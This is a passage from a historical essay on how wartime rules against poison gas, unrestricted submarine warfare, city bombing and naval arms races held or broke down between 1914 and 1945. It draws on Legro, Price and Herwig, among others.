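The French fired tear-gas rifle grenades in August 1914. In October the Germans fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that combined shrapnel with an irritant powder, and in January 1915 they tried tear-gas shells against the Russians at Bolimów. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* reports that the German chemicals had little effect in either battle, and the army looked for another method. The chemist Fritz Haber suggested firing gas from trench mortars, but the army staff told him that Germany lacked the capacity to produce the ammunition, according to HistoryNet. He then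 proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. German industry could supply this method, which also happened to avoid the word "projectile" in the Hague declaration.

On 22 April 1915 German troops opened 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front near Ypres in Belgium and released about 150 tons of chlorine. The French and Algerian soldiers opposite had no protection. Those who could still run fled, leaving a gap some four miles wide, and the Germans captured more than 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns. The Allied propaganda figure of 5,000 dead was probably exaggerated. General Erich von Falkenhayn, the German commander, had intended the attack mainly to hide troop movements to the east and had no reserves ready to exploit it.

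The survival reading, that states set promises aside when they fear destruction, does not fit this case well. Germany held most of Belgium and part of France at the time, and Falkenhayn was trying out a new weapon as a diversion. He did want to break the deadlock, and Mattox's *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* quotes his complaint that ordinary weapons "often failed completely" against trenches. But if frustration with a stalemate was enough for Germany to set its promise aside, the threshold was well below fear of destruction.

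Germany's defenders replied that it had broken no promise because cylinders were not projectiles, and one German newspaper called the drifting gas an extraordinarily mild method of war. The British prime minister, H. H. Asquith, privately told King George V that the attack at Ypres perhaps did not breach the literal terms. The argument was weaker than he allowed, because the convention on land warfare banned poison however an army delivered it. Vec describes how military necessity and ethical standards clashed in the legal debate over the meaning of that ban. The doctrine of *Kriegsraison* would have excused the attack in any case, but the cylinder argument let Germany claim that it was still keeping the rules, which Walzer would call a tribute to them.

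Some Germans foresaw that the Allies would respond with gas of their own. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army on the Western Front, pointed out that the wind there usually blew from the west, towards the German lines. Rudolf Binding, an officer, wrote in his diary that "the entire world will rage about it at first and then imitate us."

The Allies took five months to copy the German gas attack. In *Sir John French on the Use of Poison Gas* (French, 1915), a despatch from June 1915, the British commander on the Western Front regretted that a German army known for chivalry had "stooped" to such devices. He had asked London for gas of his own the day after the attack. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, wanted the cabinet to decide before Britain fell "to the level of the degraded Germans", and the cabinet discussed it at several meetings before agreeing. France's leaders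 decided within 48 hours, with no real political debate, reasoning that Germany had freed them from their promise.

The rule still had a small effect. In June 1915 France ordered shells filled with hydrocyanic acid, which it expected to be lethal. Using them would plainly have broken the declaration, and the government held them back until the battle of Verdun in 1916. The delay lasted less than a year, and France used other gases in the meantime.

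Britain attacked with gas at Loos on 25 September 1915, using about 5,500 cylinders and 150 tons of chlorine. The gas helped the infantry advance in places, but the air was almost still, and elsewhere the gas hung over the British trenches. In the first three days it injured more than 2,600 British soldiers and killed seven. Britain suffered over 50,000 casualties in the battle and did not achieve a breakthrough.

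The British called their gas a reprisal but did not offer to stop if Germany did. Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded part of the attack at Loos, wanted gas because he thought the infantry could not succeed without it. After that, neither side had much reason to treat gas as a punishment. The Germans introduced phosgene, a more poisonous lung gas, in December 1915 and mustard gas in July 1917. Mustard gas burns the skin, and the masks of the day did not protect against it. By the end of the war, about half of German artillery ammunition and a quarter of British contained gas. In February 1918 the ICRC appealed to both sides to stop using gas, but neither did.

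Germany gained little from using gas first. The Allies had basic protection within three weeks of Ypres, and the wind favoured them, as Rupprecht had predicted. The British launched about 150 gas-cloud attacks on the Western Front and the Germans about 50. Mustard gas gave Germany a longer lead, because the British had none of their own until September 1918, but gas never broke the deadlock. Mattox gives a total of about 1.29 million gas casualties, of whom some 93 percent survived, which implies around 90,000 deaths. The British official historian, Sir James Edmonds, concluded that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". Other historians rate it higher as a means of exhausting troops, who had to fight for hours in masks.

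### The blockade and the first submarine campaigns

Older rules governed the war at sea. Under prize law a warship could stop an enemy merchant ship, search it and in some cases sink it, but only after bringing the crew and passengers to safety. A submarine could do this only by surfacing, where a single hidden gun on the merchant ship might sink it, and it had no room for the people on board. Following the rule therefore hurt Germany's war effort much more than following the ban on expanding bullets did.

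Britain also bent the law. In November 1914 it declared the whole North Sea a military area, citing German minelaying, and it treated food bound for Germany as contraband. Traditional law allowed a navy to close off enemy ports with ships stationed nearby, but mines and submarines had made this too dangerous, so Britain controlled the distant exits to the ocean instead. It interfered with neutral trade on a scale that neutrals, including the United States, considered illegal. The German health office later attributed 730,000 deaths to the blockade, a figure cited in Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*.

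That same November the German admiral Friedrich von Ingenohl urged that "we should free ourselves from all scruples", as quoted in Roads to the Great War's *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Resumes in February 1917* (2014). Germany had about 28 submarines, or U-boats, few of which could be at sea at once. Tirpitz gave an American reporter the public justification: "England wants to starve us into submission; we can play the same game."

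In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone in which its U-boats would sink enemy merchant ships, possibly without warning, and called this a reprisal for the blockade. Britain answered in March by stopping all trade with Germany, and called that a reprisal for the war zone. Both governments had a real grievance, and each reprisal gave the other side grounds for its next one. Neither would go back to the old rules first, so the effect was a race.

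On 7 May 1915 a U-boat torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania* off Ireland and killed 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans. President Woodrow Wilson protested, and after further American deaths that summer Germany restricted its attacks. In March 1916 a U-boat torpedoed the *Sussex*, a French passenger ferry, and Wilson threatened to break off relations. In May Germany promised, in what became known as the Sussex pledge, to stop sinking merchant ships without warning or without saving lives, unless they tried to escape or resist. Wilson accepted the pledge but rejected Germany's condition that the United States make Britain obey international law as well.

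Germany then held back for about nine months, while its people were going hungry and many of its admirals thought they had the weapon to win the war. The sweeping reading cannot explain that. But Germany's restraint depended on the risk that a powerful neutral country might join the other side, so it was not much of a success for the rule either. Once German leaders decided that American entry would not matter, they had no reason to keep the pledge.

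### Holtzendorff's calculation

Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the German naval staff, made the case for that decision on 22 December 1916 in a secret memorandum to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (1916). He estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. U-boats obeying prize law had recently been sinking around 400,000 tons a month, and he expected them to sink 600,000 if they could attack every ship without warning. He also expected the danger to frighten off two-fifths of the three million tons of neutral shipping. His argument depends on how much more shipping Britain would lose over five months of unrestricted attacks than over five months of attacks under prize law.

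| | Under prize law | Without restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 2.0 million tons | 3.0 million tons |
| Neutral ships frightened away | none counted | 1.2 million tons |
| Total loss to Britain | 2.0 million tons | 4.2 million tons |
| Share of the shipping that supplied Britain | about 19% | about 39% |

So breaking the rule would double the damage, and more than half of the extra 2.2 million tons would come from ships kept away by fear. Holtzendorff called panic an indispensable condition of success and wanted the campaign to begin the moment Germany announced it, so that neutrals would have no time to negotiate. Germany informed Washington on 31 January 1917 and began the campaign the next day.

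Harvests had been poor around the world, and Holtzendorff thought Britain would have to sue for peace within five months, before the new crop came in. War with the United States was a serious matter, he wrote, but American troops could not cross in large numbers without ships, and American money could not replace those that were sunk. If Germany missed the chance, he expected only mutual exhaustion, in which Germany could not "guarantee our future as a world Power".

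German leaders were more frightened than Falkenhayn had been at Ypres, and this time the evidence of their fear dates from before the breach. But the memorandum treats survival and standing as a great power as almost the same thing, which is very close to the confusion Hendrickson warned about. A compromise peace in 1917 would have ended Germany's hopes of expansion, and perhaps the careers of the men who had promised victory, but Germany would have survived.

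Holtzendorff's description of the alternatives also settled the decision. Suppose victory is worth 10 to Germany, an exhausted peace 4, and defeat after American entry 0. The gamble is then better than waiting only if the chance of success is above 40 percent. If the peace is worth only 1, any chance above 10 percent is enough. Holtzendorff described the exhausted peace as a kind of defeat and put the chance of success close to certainty.

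The sociologist Max Weber lobbied against the submarine campaign in the spring of 1916, and Karl Helfferich, a senior minister, criticised the navy's statistics three times in the second half of the year. But as Herwig shows, even the opponents argued over tonnage and wheat, which left the navy's experts in charge of the debate. On 9 January 1917 the Kaiser, the chancellor and the commanders approved the campaign. Hindenburg had said the day before that they fully expected war with America and that "the situation cannot get any worse."

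### What the breach bought

The U-boats did what Holtzendorff had promised. They sank 520,412 tons of shipping in February, 564,497 in March and 860,334 in April, according to 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*. Herwig puts the average for the first four months at about 630,000 tons a month. In April the head of the British navy, Sir John Jellicoe, told an American admiral that Germany would win unless the losses stopped. When the admiral asked for a solution, Jellicoe replied, "Absolutely none that we can see now."

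Britain did not sue for peace, mainly because Holtzendorff had predicted the sinkings correctly but misjudged their effects. He had assumed that the British were too undisciplined to accept food controls, but they mixed other flours into their bread, ploughed up grassland and gave grain priority on the remaining ships. Four ships a day could carry all the grain the country needed. He had also taken the American harvest of 1916 as normal, when it was unusually bad. He expected most of the gain to come from frightening away neutral ships, but fewer stayed away than he needed, and Germany soon had to sign agreements that let its neutral neighbours go on trading with Britain.

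From May the British also grouped merchant ships into convoys with naval escorts, which Holtzendorff had dismissed as easy targets. Herwig reports that only 393 of the 95,000 ships that sailed in convoy were lost. According to figures in Weapons and Warfare, monthly losses had fallen to about 412,000 tons by December, nearly the level the U-boats had reached under prize law before the campaign.

The United States broke off relations on 3 February and declared war on 6 April. At first the admirals seemed right about its army, since only 225,000 American soldiers had landed in France by the end of 1917. But Britain was still fighting when their deadline passed in August, and nobody had planned for what came next. In the summer of 1918 about 10,000 Americans were arriving each day, and U-boats torpedoed no troop transports on the way to France. Almost half of the men under US Navy escort crossed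 in German liners that had been stuck in American ports and that their crews were supposed to have wrecked. The U-boat service lost 199 boats and 5,249 men, half of its force.

American credit may have mattered as much as the troops. Early in 1917 Britain was running short of the gold and securities it used to pay for American supplies, and after the United States entered the war, its government lent the Allies the money. In March, six weeks into the campaign, revolution overthrew the Tsar, and by the end of the year Russia had stopped fighting. If Germany had kept the Sussex pledge until the summer, it might have faced a nearly bankrupt Britain and an exhausted France, with no enemy in the east and no American army on its way. Nobody in Berlin could have known this in January, but Holtzendorff's memorandum gave no value to waiting to see how the war developed.

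## Naval treaties and the Second World War, 1919 to 1945

The strongest navies ended the First World War with bigger building plans than they had at its start. The United States had a programme of sixteen capital ships under way, Japan wanted sixteen modern ones, and Britain, which owed the Americans a great deal of money, had ordered four huge battlecruisers to avoid falling behind. In February 1922 all three agreed to stop these programmes, and they kept to the agreement for about fourteen years.

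### Counting battleships

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap thirty American capital ships, finished and unfinished. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922, five powers abandoned their building programmes and accepted a ceiling on the total tonnage of their capital ships. The treaty also limited any new capital ship to 35,000 tons (FCDO, 1924), so each ceiling can be read as a number of ships of the largest permitted size.

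| | Capital ships (tons) | Number at 35,000 tons each | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

The treaty provided for no inspectors, and they were hardly necessary. A battleship took about three years to build, on one of a few slipways long enough to hold it, with guns and armour from a handful of factories. Foreign naval attachés could watch most of this. Even in the British panic of 1909, people were arguing about how fast Germany was building its ships, and by 1912 anyone could count them. Rivals would probably have noticed a forbidden battleship well before it was ready to fight, and could have started one of their own. Being cheated would therefore have done them fairly little harm, and Jervis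 expected states to need less trust in that situation.

Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives two reasons. Moderates in Tokyo thought an arms race would burden the economy, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet as well. Many of Katō's officers disagreed. Their planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be half as large again as the defender's. With 70 percent of the American tonnage, Japan would face odds of 1.43 to 1 and could expect to hold. With 60 percent, the odds would be 1.67 to 1. (American codebreakers were reading the delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60.)

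Another clause made the lower figure easier to accept. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without a strong base beyond Hawaii, the American fleet would have had to fight at the end of a very long supply line, and the Japanese fleet would have faced the same problem if it attacked eastward. The clause therefore reduced both navies' ability to attack each other but not their ability to defend themselves.

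Competition moved to smaller ships, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The treaty defined a capital ship as one of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches, and soon all five navies were building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns. Britain, Japan and the United States tried to limit these ships too at Geneva in 1927, but failed because the British wanted many small cruisers to guard their trade routes while the Americans wanted fewer, larger ones for the Pacific. In April 1930 the three countries agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the London Naval Treaty. The parties to that treaty also agreed to lay down no replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

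The limits also pushed navies towards aircraft carriers. According to a U.S. Navy history, navies had already used most of their battleship allowance but little of their carrier allowance, and each party could convert two existing hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Two of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, later launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor.

Some states cheated, mostly in small ways. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit, since foreigners could count ships more easily than they could measure their tonnage. The system ended because Japan withdrew, not because of cheating. The Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, pushed the London treaty through over the objections of his naval staff, and a nationalist shot him in November 1930. Officers who hated the treaties took over the navy in the next few years, while the army conquered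 Manchuria. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In November 1937 Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons.

Japan left the treaty because its aims had changed. Its government wanted to dominate East Asia and no longer preferred mutual restraint to a race, and verification can't change such a preference. Battleships were as easy to count in 1934 as in 1922, and nobody had built a secret fleet against Japan. A realist may fairly say that the treaty held for as long as it suited the parties, but that was fourteen years, and Japan gave the others two years' warning before it left.

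### Germany rearms in secret

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. Germany had no share in writing the treaty and its rivals accepted no matching limits, so reciprocity gave it little reason to comply. The German navy used a front company in the Netherlands to design submarines. The army ran a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school near Kazan and a gas-testing site in the Soviet Union, which was also diplomatically isolated. In return, the Soviet army got German training and technology. Lipetsk trained only about a hundred fighter pilots before it closed in 1933, but the schools let German officers keep up with weapons the treaty banned.

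Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy from 1928, admitted at the Nuremberg trial of surviving German leaders in 1945 and 1946 that the navy had violated the Treaty of Versailles. He called this "a matter of honor for every man" and said most of the violations were minor, according to the tribunal's judgment, which is reproduced on the French history website PHDN.

Allied inspectors worked in Germany for much of the 1920s and were still there when its secret dealings with the Soviet army became public. The *Manchester Guardian* reported the dealings in December 1926, and Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, denounced them in parliament the same month. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors a few weeks later. Discovering a breach helps only if somebody is willing to act on it, and by then Britain in particular cared more about improving relations with Germany than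 about enforcing the Treaty of Versailles.

### The submarine rules

The war that began in 1939 tested three rules about the use of weapons. The rule on submarines was probably the clearest. Britain had wanted to abolish submarines after 1918, but France refused, so the powers wrote the old prize law into the London treaty of 1930. It required submarines to bring passengers and crew to safety before sinking a merchant ship. The submarine articles had no expiry date. A protocol of November 1936 repeated them for other states to join, and Germany joined that month. Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States had then all accepted the same rule in the same words.

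On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a U-boat torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. Hitler still hoped to make peace with Britain and had told the navy to follow the rules, so the captain had broken his orders. But by the end of September U-boats were allowed to sink ships that used their radios to report them. By the middle of October they were allowed to attack almost any enemy merchant ship without warning, and before the end of the year Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, had told his captains not to rescue survivors. The British armed their merchant ships and told them to ram submarines when they could, which made it as dangerous for a U-boat to surface and give warning as it had been in 1915.

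The United States had entered the First World War largely because of unrestricted submarine warfare. But on 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered American forces to begin unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. He did not wait to see how Japanese submarines would behave, so it is hard to call the order a reprisal. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost.

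At Nuremberg, Dönitz's lawyer sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes the lawyer as saying he wanted to show that German conduct was legal because the Americans had interpreted the London agreement exactly as the Germans had, not that both sides were guilty.

The tribunal only partly agreed. It would not convict Dönitz for attacking British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them and made them part of its warning system. But he had also declared zones in which his U-boats sank neutral ships on sight, and the protocol made no exception for zones. When the defence argued that aircraft had made rescue too dangerous, the tribunal, as PHDN gives the judgment, answered that this might be true, but that a commander who could not rescue was not allowed to sink a merchant ship and had to let it pass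 "harmless before his periscope". On the charge that Dönitz had ordered the killing of shipwrecked survivors, the tribunal found the evidence insufficient, but his orders ambiguous enough to "deserve the strongest censure".

The tribunal found Dönitz guilty of breaking the submarine rules, which it treated as still in force, but did not punish him for it. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Nimitz's answer that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz served ten years on other counts.

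The survival reading fits these cases poorly. In October 1939 Germany had just conquered Poland, and in December 1941 no American official expected Japan to occupy California and end the republic. Both governments dropped the rule, as Germany had in 1917, because it kept them from waging a useful campaign.

### Bombing, one step at a time

No treaty dealt specifically with bombing from the air. The Hague rules of 1907 forbade attacks on undefended towns. Lawyers drafted fuller rules for air war in 1923, but no government ratified them. On 1 September 1939, as German aircraft were attacking Poland, President Roosevelt issued *An Appeal to Great Britain, France, Italy, Germany, and Poland to Refrain*, asking each government to declare that it would "under no circumstances" bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided that its opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed.

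| Date | Place | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Warsaw | 25,000 civilians in the whole siege, from shells as well as bombs |
| 14 May 1940 | Rotterdam | 850 |
| 25–29 August 1940 | Berlin | 10 |
| September 1940 to May 1941 | London and other British cities | 43,000 |
| 24 July to 3 August 1943 | Hamburg | 37,000 |
| 13–15 February 1945 | Dresden | up to 25,000 |
| 9–10 March 1945 | Tokyo | 100,000, though some estimates are lower |

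Each early step toward bombing cities came with an excuse. The Germans said Warsaw was a defended city, and the Polish army was indeed holding it. Rotterdam was also on the front line, though its commander was already negotiating a surrender when the bombers arrived. The next day the British cabinet allowed the Royal Air Force (RAF) to attack industry in the Ruhr, and bombs aimed at factories in the dark fell on the houses around them.

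On the night of 24 August 1940 German crews bombed central London, apparently because they had lost their way. The RAF raided Berlin the following night and again a few nights later. Hitler threatened to wipe out British cities in return, and on 7 September the German air force began the long campaign against London known as the Blitz. By then each government could describe almost anything it did as a reprisal. No one had announced an end to the promise to Roosevelt, which had lasted about a year.

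The RAF also struggled to hit its targets at night. In August 1941 a British civil servant, David Butt, compared photographs taken on night raids with the crews' reports. Of the crews who said they had attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. The RAF responded by choosing a target large enough to hit, rather than concluding that bombing did not work. Under a directive of 14 February 1942, Bomber Command was to aim at "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially that of industrial workers. The next day the head of the air force made clear that the aiming points should be built-up areas rather than dockyards or factories.

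Walzer had the bombing of German cities in mind when he wrote about supreme emergency, so the timing of that bombing matters. Britain was in the greatest danger in the summer of 1940, when its bombers killed few Germans. By February 1942 it had the Soviet Union and the United States on its side. Bomber Command dropped about three-quarters of its wartime tonnage in 1944 and 1945, when nobody in London feared defeat. If fear had driven the bombing, the bombing should have eased as the danger passed. Fear may explain why Britain put so much of its industry into heavy bombers, and once it had them it was reluctant to leave them idle.

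American officers had built their doctrine around precise attacks on factories, and in Europe they mostly kept to it, at least in their choice of targets. Over Japan, wind and cloud spoiled the results of such attacks. In March 1945 General Curtis LeMay sent his bombers over Tokyo at night and at low altitude to drop incendiaries on the city's wooden houses. The raid, five months before Hiroshima, was the deadliest air raid of the war.

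### Gas stays in the depots

The Washington conference also produced a ban on gas. *Norms and Deterrence*, by Price and Tannenwald, describes how a committee of experts there unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but Hughes pushed through a complete ban on its first use. Delegates accepted the ban because they thought it neither new nor important. The Hague declaration had already banned gas shells, and it had not prevented their use in the First World War. The chemical industry had also helped, unintentionally. To win tariffs and save the armies' gas departments, its lobbyists had exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks, and the frightened public asked for a ban.

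That treaty never took effect because France objected to its clauses on submarines, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 reused its wording. The protocol banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and many parties reserved the right to answer a gas attack with gas. Japan did not ratify the protocol, and neither did the United States, which had proposed it. *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (Bunn 1969) describes how the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service enlisted veterans, chemists and the chemical industry to oppose the protocol, and how Senator James Wadsworth argued that states would abandon it in wartime.

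Italy had been a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war, since 1928. Ethiopia joined on 18 September 1935, about two weeks before Italy invaded it, but the Italians still used mustard gas there. They argued that Ethiopia was not worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Ethiopia had no gas of its own with which to retaliate.

Many people therefore expected gas to be used in the next European war. In September 1939 Britain and France promised to observe the protocol if Germany did, and Germany made the same promise. In April 1940 British staff officers warned, according to The Herald, that the policy of using gas only in retaliation might change "when the gloves are really off".

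Britain came close to abandoning restraint after the fall of France, when it expected an invasion. The head of the army, Sir John Dill, argued in a memorandum that a country whose existence was at stake "should not hesitate to adopt whatever means" offered the best chance of success. Von Hippel (2022) quotes the passage and adds that Churchill felt the same way. The memorandum states the survival reading very plainly, and Dill wrote it before the event. The Germans never landed, so nobody can say whether the cabinet would have acted on his argument.

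In October 1940 the British Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) also set out how the RAF would answer a German gas attack. It recommended using gas bombs "against the civilian population", as about a quarter of the bomb load, and suggested the Ruhr as the best target. The two sides showed restraint in using chemical weapons but not in building them. By the end of the war, von Hippel writes, they had built up half a million tons, five times the amount used in the First World War.

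Gas stocks near the front were dangerous even if neither side used them. On 2 December 1943 German bombers hit the Italian port of Bari, where an American ship was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. At least 617 servicemen and sailors suffered mustard burns and 83 of them died, some because the Allies had kept the cargo secret from the doctors. When the news leaked, the Allied chiefs announced that they would use gas only if the enemy used it first.

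The rule did not hold in Asia. Welles's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in June 1942 China's foreign minister brought the American government a telegram that reported gas shells and gas bombs in eastern Chekiang and asked for a threat of retaliation. Within days, Roosevelt promised Japan "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it continued, in his *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (1942). A reference work from ABC-CLIO notes that Japan used chemical and biological weapons against Chinese soldiers and civilians but avoided using them on American or British troops.

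Roosevelt's threats to retaliate with poison gas grew stronger as American stocks of it increased. Early in 1942 his war secretary, Henry Stimson, advised the government to "keep our mouths shut" about gas, apparently because the army was not ready to answer an attack. On 8 June 1943, with preparations further along, Roosevelt warned all the Axis powers that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas, that the United States would never use it first, and that anyone who did could expect "full and swift retaliation in kind". Berlin radio replied that the Anglo-Saxons always wanted an alibi for using forbidden weapons, according to *No Gas Warfare* (Grey River Argus, 1943).

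Germany had a nerve agent, tabun, that the Allies did not know about. Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist, had discovered it in 1936 while looking for insecticides. It kills in tiny amounts and can enter through the skin. A factory was making it by 1942. In May 1943 Hitler discussed using gas on the Soviet army with Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and Otto Ambros, an industrial chemist. Ambros said that the Allies could produce more gas than Germany. Hitler accepted this for the older gases but said that only Germany had tabun. Ambros replied that the Allies knew about tabun and could make more of that too.

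Ambros was wrong. Von Hippel suggests that he had noticed that American journals had stopped mentioning related chemicals, and that the censors were keeping information about the insecticide DDT secret. Hitler held back from an attack partly because he feared a weapon his enemies did not have, though they did have plenty of mustard gas and the aircraft to deliver it.

Churchill came closer to using gas than Roosevelt did. In a minute of 6 July 1944, while German flying bombs were hitting London, he asked his military chiefs for a study of gas attacks on Germany. He thought it absurd to consider morality, arguing that everyone had used gas in the last war. The bombing of open cities had been considered forbidden then, but now everyone did it as a matter of course, so he saw the matter as "simply a question of fashion". He wanted the study done "in cold blood by sensible people" and expected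 to wait weeks or months before asking for an attack.

Langworth (2013), who defends Churchill's record, stresses that Churchill was thinking mainly of mustard gas, which most victims survive, and that he had asked for a study rather than an attack. Even so, Churchill was considering first use, which he had publicly ruled out two years before. The chiefs of staff replied that they were ready but doubted that gas would be decisive. They opposed the idea, and Churchill grudgingly gave way.

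The restraint that held in Europe applied to battle between armed powers and did not protect people in German hands. In the same years Germany murdered millions of Jews, a great many of them with gas. Moon's *Pressing at the Limits* recounts that in September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to threaten retaliation in kind unless the gassing stopped. The Allies issued no such warning.

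### Why gas and not the others?

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for restraint in using gas, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Hitler listened to Ambros. Japan and Italy used gas on enemies who could not retaliate with it. Bunn reports that Frederic Brown, an American officer who went through many of the British papers, concluded that fear of German retaliation was the main reason Britain held back.

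Price and Tannenwald raise two objections to the view that fear of retaliation prevented gas warfare. The first is that states have also held back when they had nothing to fear. By 1945 Japan could not have retaliated against an American gas attack, and gas would have been very effective against soldiers dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, yet the United States did not use it. The second is that the threat of retaliation did not prevent the bombing of cities such as London and Hamburg, even though each side knew the other could bomb its cities in return.Xplaining the restraint on gas therefore requires a reason why the threat worked for gas and not for bombing.

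Another explanation, partly right and particularly so for Germany in 1940, is that gas was not worth using. It had never broken the deadlock in the First World War, trained troops had masks, and an army moving quickly does not want to advance through its own gas. But military staffs judged gas useful on many occasions, as Price and Tannenwald point out, and British officers thought it would work against a landing on their own beaches.

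Richard Price argues that decades of treaties and speeches had stigmatised gas as a weapon that civilised states did not use against each other, and that this stigma made them fear retaliation with gas much more than with fire bombs. The same history helps explain why Italy and Japan could use gas against people they regarded as less civilised. Brown called the legal restraints "moderately effective, but in an unanticipated sense", since the treaties fed officers' dislike of gas and gave them an excuse not to prepare for it. Roosevelt also disliked gas. In his *Letter to the Senate on Chemicals in Warfare*, he refused to let the army's gas service call itself a corps and said he hoped to abolish the service one day.

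But stigma does not easily explain what happened with the other two weapons. After the *Lusitania*, few practices were more notorious than sinking passenger ships without warning, yet the submarine rule was the first to collapse.

In *Cooperation under Fire*, Jeffrey Legro (1995) used German, British, American and Soviet documents to examine why limits on submarine attacks, city bombing and gas fared so differently between the same enemies. The comparison is a good one because the hatred and the stakes were much the same in each case, so they cannot explain the difference. Legro found that the cultures of the military organisations accounted for what governments wanted, while the balance of power and international norms did not. Each service had settled beliefs about how to fight, and a rule tended to survive when it fitted them.

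| | Submarines | City bombing | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in 1939 | Clear treaty, accepted by all the main naval powers | Promises to Roosevelt, but no treaty on air war | Clear treaty, without the United States and Japan |
| Could the victim reply in kind? | Hardly, in the Atlantic, where Germany had few merchant ships left at sea | Yes | Yes in Europe, no in China |
| Who expected to win with it? | The German U-boat arm, later the US Navy | The RAF | No major service |
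| What happened | Broke within weeks | Eroded between 1939 and 1942 | Held in Europe |

Only the third row, the armed services' own attitudes to each weapon, matches the outcomes. The submarine rule was the clearest in law but did not last longest, and the threat of retaliation did not protect cities. Dönitz had trained his crews for a war on trade, and the RAF had justified its existence as a separate service by arguing that bombers could win wars. Gas, by contrast, belonged to small specialist branches that the rest of the army regarded with some distaste.

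That row fits the argument from military value nearly as well as it fits Legro's, since armed services like weapons that work. The two arguments lead to different predictions where a service's beliefs did not match the evidence, and two such cases favour Legro's. In 1941 the evidence showed that the RAF could not hit its targets, but it changed the targets and went on bombing. In 1945 gas looked useful in the Pacific, but the American Joint Chiefs never recommended it to the president. Bunn thinks that personal and institutional distaste probably played a major part in this.

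The Pacific case also comes about as close as any in this war to refuting the sweeping reading of the proverb. American officers had the weapon, thought it might shorten the war, and had little reason to fear retaliation, but they did not use it. Their restraint was not a sign of gentleness, since American forces were burning Japanese cities at the time.

Of the four explanations, Legro's probably best accounts for why the three rules fared differently, but it doesn't make the others redundant. Three weapons in one war are few cases for testing four explanations. Evidence of a service's culture, like evidence of a government's fear, must also predate the conduct it is meant to explain, so here it has to come from doctrine and training before 1939. Legro gives less weight than Brown does to German scruples about gas. In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, Legro (2000) writes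 that the German army and its chemists had "no qualms" about it. When war came, many of the newest agents were not ready to fire, early victories made them seem unnecessary, and raw materials ran short. Fear of retaliation also mattered, at least to the armed forces.

Fear of retaliation seems to have mattered most at the end of the war. By the winter of 1944, Hitler's government faced destruction, had thousands of tons of tabun and cared nothing for the rule against gas, so the survival reading implies that it would have used gas. Goebbels and Robert Ley, another senior Nazi, urged Hitler to do so. Speer testified at Nuremberg that sensible army officers thought the idea insane, because the Allies controlled the air and would have retaliated against German cities.

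## The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap, 1939 to 1961

Hitler held back from using tabun partly because he wrongly believed that the Allies had it too. In the same years, scientists in Britain and the United States worked on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would have one first, but Germany never made a serious attempt to build one. At the end of the 1950s, American officials made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles.

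In both cases the Americans learned the truth while their own programmes were still running. A state that learns this should stop racing if it is in a trust dilemma and carry on if it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Racing Germany to the bomb

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. He kept the idea to himself for six years. In the winter of 1938–39, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, feared what they would do with the discovery. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that a single bomb, "carried by boat and exploded in a port", might destroy the port and some of the land around it (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

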